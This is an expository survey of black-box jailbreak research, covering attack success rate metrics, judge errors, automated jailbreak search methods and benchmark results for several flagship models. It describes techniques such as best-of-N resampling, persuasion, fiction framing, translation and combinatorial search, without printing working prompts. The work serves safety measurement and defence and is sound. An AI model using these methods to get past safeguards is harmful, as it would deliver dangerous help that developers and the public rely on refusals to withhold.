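# Black-box jailbreaks: automated discovery, patching and multi-turn attacks

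## What is a black-box jailbreak, and which questions about it are open?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the large language models behind their public chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give such help anyway. It is black-box if whoever found it could see only the model's replies, not its inner workings. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its first release. Developers have kept updating their models against them.

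### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The model's developer sets these restrictions. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, which override an application's instructions. Companies that build a product on a language model usually start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. In a direct prompt injection, the user adds text that displaces those instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, a stranger might send someone an email containing orders for the assistant that sorts their inbox.

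Both kinds of injection exploit the same weakness. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, points out that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, any part of which can influence the reply. In practice jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since a user may override a system prompt to get forbidden help, and usage of the terms remains unsettled. Willison objected in a blog note, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison (2024) later wrote in a headline that the two "are not the same thing". NIST's 2025 edition lists jailbreaks and direct prompt injections separately under direct prompting attacks.

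### Black-box access

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read replies. Someone with white-box access also has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. Ordinary customers have black-box access when a company runs a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet, so black-box results come closest to showing what a member of the public could do.

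Black-box attackers can have different levels of access. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker a chat window, with no way to change the system prompt or rewrite earlier messages. Developers who use a model through a programming interface can often do both, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the research organisation FAR.AI, includes attacks that act on the system prompt and the message history. NIST notes that some services also return the probabilities of alternative words, which is more than a strict black box allows. A success rate measured in one of these settings may not hold in another.

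Lacking access to a model's internals hinders an attacker less than one might expect. Anwar and colleagues reported in 2024 that attacks exploiting a language model's internals were slower and less reliable than their counterparts for images, and did not perform significantly better than black-box attacks. They attributed this to text being discrete, since a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker can also search for attacks using full access to a model whose weights are public, then try them on a closed system.

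### The layers an attack meets

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers first pretrain a model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples and human preferences so that it follows instructions but declines harmful ones. This prevents many harmful responses to plain requests. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's own finding that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

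Many developers place classifiers around the model. These are separate models that read text and block what they classify as harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Timm and colleagues recommend also screening the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, and note that a screen can use the model's internal signals as well as text. Anwar and colleagues consider checking the output a very strong baseline defence wherever harmful output is easy to recognise. They add that, however accurate the classifier is, several innocuous answers may add up to something it would have blocked as a whole.

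The last defence is account monitoring. Refusal training and classifiers mostly deal with the current exchange, whereas a provider that monitors accounts looks at what a customer has sent over days or weeks, and can close the account. This should matter most against automated search, which may send many queries before one succeeds. There is little public evidence on account monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts monitoring after deployment among the layers that together strengthen protection, but a test that ends when the model replies cannot measure what a suspension a day later would have prevented.

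How well the layers work together varies widely between developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that layered systems have improved but attackers still succeed at a high rate. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each of four flagship models, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They excluded methods that adjust an attack to the target's replies, so the zeros are evidence of resistance to common, ready-made attacks, not to an attacker who keeps adapting.

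### Attempts and turns

An attacker's persistence can be measured by the number of attempts and by the number of turns in each attempt, where a turn is one message from the user plus the reply. For example, a museum runs a treasure hunt for children with a chatbot trained to give hints but never to reveal where the last clue is. Mia asks where it is, gets a refusal, then opens a new window and asks again in other words. She has made two attempts of one turn each. Tom stays in a single window and chats about the building, the hunt and the clue, and the chatbot reveals the location in reply to his sixth message. He has made one attempt of six turns.

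If we count only attempts, Tom made one, although he sent three times as many messages as Mia. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within its allowed attempts. It can therefore make either long or short conversations look more effective than they are, depending on what counts toward the limit.

### Why safety training fails

Most later work repeats two explanations from Wei and colleagues for why jailbreaks work, one of which they call mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers such a wide range of text that a model picks up skills nobody planned for, such as reading obscure encodings, while safety training uses far fewer and more uniform examples. If a request arrives in a form that only pretraining covered, the model can understand it and answer as if it had no safety training.

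Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims are compatible on most inputs. An attacker looks for an input where they conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing very improbable text. On some of these inputs, the model produces harmful output instead of refusing.

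Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks on each principle and then removing the part that should make them work. When they reversed the instructions that had set obedience against refusal, one such attack failed on every prompt in the dataset. Intact attacks of these kinds succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on the leading models of 2023, counting any on-topic answer as a success regardless of its quality.

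They argued that making a model larger does not remove a conflict in its training objective, and may give it more skills that safety training does not cover. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they guard. A small classifier, for example, may fail to recognise a request that the large model behind it can interpret. But their argument concerns safety training as it stood in 2023, and does not show that a layered system must fail. Two systems resisted every ready-made attack in the FAR.AI tests, which is some reason to think that it need not.

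*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds lack of robustness as a third cause. Safety training covers some kinds of harmful request with too few examples, and a small change to the input can then get the model to answer. The difference between this and mismatched generalisation seems to be one of degree, since both come from missing examples.

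*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination lies outside anything in the safety training. If so, there are too many combinations for any developer to train against one by one. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and got more than 100 million distinct variants even after restricting which techniques could go together.

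### The open problems as Anwar and colleagues saw them

In Section 3.5 of their survey, Anwar and colleagues describe research on jailbreaks and prompt injections as still in its infancy. They first criticize how attacks are evaluated. Research teams use different criteria for success, some applied by human judges and others automatically. The attacks also have different goals, such as getting a harmful answer or making the model reveal a particular piece of information. This makes success rates hard to compare across studies.

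This is because researchers have not agreed on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and is allowed to do. Research on image classifiers could settle on conventions, such as a limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel. Anwar and colleagues write that for language models, neither the attacker's freedom of action nor the attacker's goals are clear and formalised. The example of Mia and Tom shows this on a small scale, since each study decides for itself whether six messages in one window are within the rules.

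They also sort jailbreaks into three families. Some exploit gaps in what safety training covered, some use persuasion and role play, as one might with a person, and some are produced by mathematical optimisation and often look like gibberish. Nobody knew whether making a model more robust to one family would help against the others. This is the central uncertainty for anyone hoping to fix jailbreaks in bulk, because if a fix works against only one family, attackers can switch to another.

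Transfer between models was just as poorly understood. A persuasion trick written with no particular model in mind will naturally work on several. An attack that a search procedure has tuned to one model has less reason to work on others, but researchers have often seen such attacks transfer. Anwar and colleagues list why this happens, and how to predict it, as open questions.

Eleven numbered research questions close the section. On automated discovery, they ask how to make white-box attacks more efficient and reliable, and whether optimisation could aim at something better than an initial "yes" from the model, which was the usual target at the time. Another question is whether developers can build secure systems around models that are not themselves robust, and whether researchers can design efficient adaptive attacks to test such systems. (An adaptive attack is one that its author has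 designed or retuned against the particular defence.)

Of the survey's eleven questions, the closest to patching is whether robustness to one type of attack transfers to other types. In the earlier section on fine-tuning, Anwar and colleagues ask more directly how a developer can make sure that training on a small number of known attacks generalises correctly. Such training is the standard way to patch a flaw, but red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, is often manual and yields few examples. They worry that a model may learn a superficial feature of those examples and stay open to the same method in a new form. Two years later, Timm and colleagues designed their tests expecting this to still be true. They assume that providers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so they rewrite each one around the same underlying mechanism before using it.

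None of the eleven questions mentions attacks that unfold over several turns. The closest is about whether a model can correct its course after it has begun to comply, and the discussion behind it concerns a single reply. The survey also gives more attention to white-box methods when it discusses automated search. The field had changed by March 2025, when NIST described automated red-teaming with an attacker model, a target model and a judge, none of which requires more than query access. NIST also listed a multi-turn attack that its inventors first carried out by hand and then automated.

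The problems of 2024 have partly become three questions about black-box practice. How far can automated search get using only a model's replies, and what resources does it need? Can a developer fix many jailbreaks at once, including ones nobody has tried yet? Do multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single prompts with the same budget? Answering each question depends on an agreed way of counting successes.

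## What does an attack success rate measure?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Nearly all claims about automated search, patching and multi-turn attacks rest on it. A judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides which replies count as successes.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the ASR as a formula. For $n$ requests and at most $K$ attempts at each, it is

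$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the target model's reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A request adds 1 to the sum if any attempt at it succeeded, and 0 if none did. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests and gets exactly one success on 20 of them. Its ASR is 40%, although 20 of the 500 replies, or 4%, were successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the name misleading because ASR measures the share of goals that the attacker reaches, not the share of attacks that work.

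The formula leaves some choices to the researcher. One is what counts as an attempt, which matters when comparing conversations with single prompts, as with Tom and Mia. Another is whether the attacker may use a different jailbreak for each request. If three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the requests, an attacker who can choose among them has an ASR of 100%, while one who must use the same jailbreak throughout has an ASR of 33%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, when they tested 37 jailbreaks on three models. No single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1, but picking the best one for each request gave averages of 0.95 or higher.

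### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $K$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 400, although the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. A patch that lowers $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the success rate over 90 attempts from about 60% to about 9%, but an attacker who can make 900 attempts still has about a 60% chance of success.

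Real attempts are often not independent. If someone rewrites each prompt in response to the last refusal, the attempts depend on one another, and the person may do better or worse than the formula predicts. If a developer has set the model to always give the same reply to the same text, a hundred identical prompts amount to one attempt. As a quick check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 means that the attempts differed.

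Requests also vary in difficulty, so putting the average $p$ into the formula always overestimates the ASR over repeated attempts. Suppose half the requests have a $p$ of 0.02 and the other half can never succeed. The average is 0.01, for which the formula gives an ASR of 60% at 90 attempts, but the true figure is about 42%.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they sent unmodified harmful requests to two Llama 2 models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, which made them much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

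Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread to make forecasts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive that for a large number of attempts $N$

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

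where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have probabilities close to zero. The more there are, the smaller $\alpha$ is and the more slowly the ASR grows. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, for example, an attack that succeeds on half the requests within 100 attempts would reach about 80% within 1,000. From 100 attempts per request, the team predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They stress that a fitted $\alpha$ belongs to one set of requests and may change with another.

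Because $\alpha$ differs between attacks, which attack is better can depend on the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Ranking these two by single attempts would put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

Best-of-N sampling is the limiting case, in which the attacker relies on repetition alone, drawing $N$ replies to a request, learning nothing from the refusals and keeping the first success. As $N$ grows, the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^N$, approaches 1 for every request whose $p$ is not exactly zero. The ASR therefore approaches the share of requests that can succeed at all, and depends less and less on how hard they are. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that success rates on the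 leading models of the time kept rising with the number of samples, up to the 10,000 tried. It described the rise as close to a power law, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the fit is clean and notes that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty is known to produce such curves. If so, the curve may reflect the mix of requests more than the model, and extending it far beyond the data would be risky.

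### False positives add up

A judge that grades $K$ replies also has $K$ chances to make a mistake. If it marks a share $f$ of failed replies as successes (its false-positive rate), and these mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false success is $1-(1-f)^K$. For an attack that never worked, a judge with a false-positive rate of 2% would report an ASR of about 64% over 50 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues use a rate of 1%, which still gives 39.5%.

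Real inflation is probably lower than this, because a judge's mistakes are likely to cluster on certain requests. False negatives do not cancel it out, because if an attack succeeds several times on a request, the judge has to flag only one of those successes. As the budget grows, false negatives therefore matter less and false positives matter more. Hughes and colleagues were aware of the problem and checked by hand every reply their automated judge flagged.

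*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked an automated judge against human labels. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, then had people label 6,642 of the replies the judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%, although the printed percentages for agreement and disagreement are reversed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, meaning the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful.

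This correction is rough because an attack may produce several flagged replies to one request, and the chance that at least one is genuine is higher than the precision for a single reply. The team therefore advises collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Using more judges helped less, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

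The paper's title refers to a test in which four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of the labelled replies. One judge had already flagged every reply in the sample, which left the doubtful cases and removed most of the plain refusals that any judge recognises. The result therefore does not show that judges guess when they grade ordinary replies. Over many attempts, though, the doubtful cases determine the ASR.

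### How judges decide

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which uses a list of phrases that models often produce when they refuse. A reply with none of these phrases counts as a success. The check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it counts nonsense as a success if none of the phrases appear.

Some researchers instead use a trained classifier, similar to those that developers place around a chatbot, except that it scores replies instead of blocking them. Its scores depend on its training examples. In rubric scoring, a general-purpose language model grades the reply against written criteria, which at least makes the definition of success explicit.

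Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, in 2024 after noticing that reported success rates often did not match what the replies contained. One earlier paper claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and printed a truncated reply as its example. Souly's team tried to reproduce the result, read the replies in full, and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

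Under the StrongREJECT rubric, the grading model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The researchers rescale both ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that does not refuse, with a 4 for being specific and a 3 for being convincing, has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5 and a score of 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both counts. Keyword matching would count that empty reply as a success. To compute an ASR from these scores, a researcher still has to choose a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5.

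To test the StrongREJECT rubric, Souly's team had five people label 1,361 replies and compared the median label with the scores of several automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, and the rubric overstated it by 0.012.

They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. They applied their 37 jailbreaks to requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. GPT-4o also did worse on harmless exam questions when the team applied those jailbreaks to them. A jailbreak can therefore prevent most refusals and still produce little useful help. The success rate of over 96% that Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 counted any on-topic answer as a success, so it may overstate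 how much the attacks would have helped an attacker.

Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to make results comparable by fixing the test conditions. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, provided a set of harmful requests, a trained classifier as the judge, and a standard length for replies. Its classifier did almost as well as the StrongREJECT rubric in Souly's comparison, overstating success by 0.013 on average. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, added explicit threat models that distinguish between black-box attacks, white-box attacks, and attacks transferred from another model.

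HarmBench standardised reply length because longer replies had led to lower success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge causes this drop. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer should not make it harmless, so the judge's error rate probably varies with length. Fixing the length makes scores more consistent, but does not show which length gives the right score.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second and the HarmBench classifier third. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. In the set that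 excluded refusals, about a third of the replies it marked as successes were failures according to the human labels.

These are good results for grading one reply at a time. But if an attack gets 50 attempts and one pass counts as success, a judge that passed 3.9% of failed replies at random would produce an ASR of 86% even if every attempt failed. The inflation for JADES would depend on how many failed attempts were plain refusals, which its 3.9% does not cover. Mu also points out that both sets are in English and that each comes from a team that built one of the competing judges.

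A rubric can give quite different results depending on the model that applies it. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT detected only 26% of the successful jailbreaks in that paper's dataset. Mu tested StrongREJECT on the same dataset with another grading model, and the results imply a detection rate of at least 74%. Researchers also change the rubric's wording. The version in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) rewords the questions and tells the judge never to refuse. Two papers reporting StrongREJECT scores may therefore have used judges with very different error rates.

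*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks, accepting some missed jailbreaks to avoid false positives. This seems sensible when an attacker has many attempts, because false positives accumulate across them. The evidence for this approach so far comes from small models and single-turn replies.

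### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much these choices can change a result. They ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. They judged the replies with keyword matching, a trained classifier, and the StrongREJECT rubric applied by a larger model, Qwen3-30B. Each attack's percentage below is the share of 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models) in which it succeeded. The last row gives the average for all eight attacks.

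| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by keyword matching and the least successful by the rubric. The team read Vicuna's 50 final replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, but the reply doesn't help anyone. In this case, the rubric's result is clearly closer to what a safety researcher wants to know.

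The other rows are harder to interpret. For fictional scenarios, the classifier counted no successes and the rubric counted 56 out of 150, so neither is consistently stricter. They may define success differently, or one may be inaccurate on fiction. We can't tell without human labels for the individual replies. The persuasion figure may also be too high, because Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive prompts as well as grading the replies, and it may have graded replies to its own prompts too leniently.

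The team also changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna, scoring with the rubric both times. At first, the fictional-scenario attack was allowed one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was allowed up to 25 replies and succeeded on 64%. When both were allowed up to five replies, the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies cannot explain the whole reversal. Still, anyone who saw only one of these comparisons would have been misled about which attack was generally stronger.

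In a final experiment, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, without a jailbreak, at a commonly used default temperature. The success rate had been 0% under all three judges with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it rose to 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. Some of the replies that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. One researcher read the replies and informally estimated, without fixed criteria, that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success.

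If that estimate is roughly right, safety training had made harmful replies to these requests rare but had not eliminated them, and a test that sampled one reply per request would have missed them all. Nguyen and colleagues consider this likely but present it as a hypothesis, because random sampling and a lenient judge may have produced some of the apparent successes.

The study is better evidence about measurement than about jailbreaks. Its three models are small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so its percentages are weak evidence about the systems companies deploy now. The study did not validate its rubric judge against independent labels. It also ran the full experiment only once and did no significance tests. With 50 requests per model, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large for that.

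### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when it makes sense to compare two success rates. They start from clinical trials, where doctors use the three-year survival rate among participants to estimate survival among patients in general. An ASR likewise estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, gets a certain kind of harmful help from a system. They argue that a sound comparison requires both rates to estimate the same quantity, which they call conceptual coherence, and to measure it accurately, which they call measurement validity.

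Some jailbreak research compares success rates that were measured with different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. Their method drew 392 replies per request and needed only one success, while the rival had a single reply. If each attempt at a request has a probability $p$ of 0.01 of succeeding, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The difference between the two reported rates therefore does not show which method is better.

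One remedy is to give the unmodified request the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this with requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which the best one had succeeded 88% of the time on a Llama 2 model with about 50 attempts. Repeating each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature succeeded 83% of the time. Their judge was not identical to the original, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model, so it is doubtful that they added anything to repetition.

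A rate can also be invalid because the requests are not harmful. The same comparison used 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major providers, but 31% to 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded without a jailbreak. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova's team considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers such questions is not necessarily unsafe, so a high ASR on them is weak evidence about its safeguards.

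Judges cause a subtler problem, because their errors can differ from one system to another. Let $\alpha$ now be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR its false-positive rate. For single attempts, the expected ASR is

$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In the paper's example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each system correctly. On the first system, it detects 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 0.46. On the second, it detects 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones, so the measured rate is 0.60. The second system looks considerably less safe, though the two are equally safe. Using the same judge therefore doesn't guarantee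 a fair comparison, even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

Something similar has happened with real models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often mistook one kind of harmless response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. In another of their tests, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

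Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack, which few currently do. It also makes sense to report them separately for a model before and after a patch, because the patched model may phrase its refusals differently or give a cautious partial answer where it used to decline. If the judge misclassifies these new responses, researchers could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the patch worked.

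## How are jailbreaks found automatically, and at what cost?

Automated jailbreak discovery is a loop with five parts. A source supplies candidate inputs, the target model replies, and a judge scores the replies. A feedback rule determines how the scores affect the next candidates. A stopping rule ends the search when a candidate works well enough or the budget runs out.

Before the children arrive, the museum with the treasure hunt could test its chatbot using a program that needs only black-box access. The program takes one of fifty ways of asking for the last clue, sends it to the chatbot, and checks whether the reply names the hiding place. If it doesn't, the program tries the next wording or has a second language model rewrite the one that failed. It stops when a reply names the hiding place or after 200 messages.

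A bad judge does more damage in a search than in a one-off test. Suppose the museum's judge counts any reply that mentions a room in the building as a success. The feedback rule will then favour wordings that make the chatbot talk about rooms, and the program may use its whole budget refining those instead of finding jailbreaks.

### Four kinds of search

The simplest kind of search recombines published jailbreak techniques. Researchers turn the techniques into interchangeable parts, which a program assembles and tests. The only feedback is whether a combination worked often enough to test further. Because no prompt depends on an earlier reply, the program can send thousands at once, and it can send the same ones to every model so that the comparison is fair. But it can't discover a technique that isn't already among its parts.

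Other searches use an attacker model, a language model that reads the target's replies and the judge's scores and rewrites the candidate. Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, a well-known early example, in 2023 and reported that it often needed fewer than twenty queries per jailbreak. Some successors develop several rewrites in parallel and drop the least promising. These methods use more of the information in each reply than recombination does, but each attempt must follow the one before, and the resulting jailbreak may work for only one request and one target. Their success also depends heavily on their budget, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they reduced the budget of a rewriting attack.

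PAIR starts from scratch with each request. Some later systems keep a library of strategies, written in general terms, and add to it whenever an attack works. For a new request, the attacker model looks up strategies that worked on similar requests. Because feedback carries over between requests, the early ones use most of the budget and later ones should need less.

Researchers can also train the attacker model by reinforcement learning, using the judge's score as the reward. Training adjusts the attacker's weights so that it produces high-scoring inputs more often. This may take many thousands of attempts, but generating each new candidate afterwards takes little compute. Such attackers tend to repeat a few high-scoring inputs, so researchers often add a reward for variety.

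Timm and colleagues call a method dynamic if it adapts to the live target's replies, as every method above except recombination does. They expect dynamic methods to do best against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop improving. But they left dynamic methods out of FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard because running a separate search for every request would have cost too much. Although the leaderboard is the most detailed public comparison of how cheaply jailbreaks can be found in different companies' models, it covers only the cheapest kind of search.

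### How FAR.AI tested four flagship models

Of FAR.AI's 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 modify or follow up on one. A program drew 1,000 combinations of techniques at random, spread evenly over the 23. One experienced red-teamer picked another 500 by hand, spread the same way, based on what had worked well in the past and without tailoring them to any particular model.

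The team tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests openly state a harmful aim. The other half are technical, and outside specialists reviewed them to check that the requested content is harmful regardless of the requester's purpose.

Running all 1,500 combinations on every request would have taken 540,000 replies per model, so the team tested in three stages. The first stage used eight requests from each domain, which took 60,000 replies. If a combination worked on at least four of the eight in a domain, the team tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, where it again had to succeed on at least half. The team then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that domain and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of them, or 75%.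 This screening saves a lot of money and misses few universal combinations. A combination that works on 75% of requests has less than a 3% chance of being dropped in the first stage.

The table shows how many universal jailbreaks the team found. The costs are for random search only.

| Model | Random search (1,000 combinations) | Expert-guided (500 combinations) | Total | Average cost per random find |
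|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the guided pool was half the size of the random one. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the guided combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

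The red-teamer's guided search seems to have found the same weaknesses as random search. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the two methods' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The red-teamer mostly left out techniques that rarely help and reused the ones that do. Random search is therefore a reasonable way to find a model's weak domains, but a poor guide to how badly an experienced attacker could exploit them.

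Repeating the requests does not explain the results either. The team sent each of the 360 requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Chouldechova and colleagues found that earlier jailbreak research lacked this kind of control.

### Why biology held up

In biology, neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and random search found none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that both companies block many biology requests before the model answers. When the team sent requests without a jailbreak, xAI's system blocked more than 80% of those about biology and Google's blocked at least 97%. Neither system blocked any requests about explosives, a topic on which both models had universal jailbreaks.

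The automated judge may be another reason for the zeros in biology. FAR.AI's team labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the judge had missed a third of the genuine successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fall below the 75% threshold. The older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, so the threshold could be reached, but the zeros are still weaker evidence than they look.

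The same problem affects the other domains less severely. Overall, the judge missed 24% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to average a score of 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the judge misses as many successes on Claude and GPT, the zeros for those models rule out only jailbreaks that work almost every time. The hand-labelled replies from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no successes, so the judge's miss rate on them is unknown.

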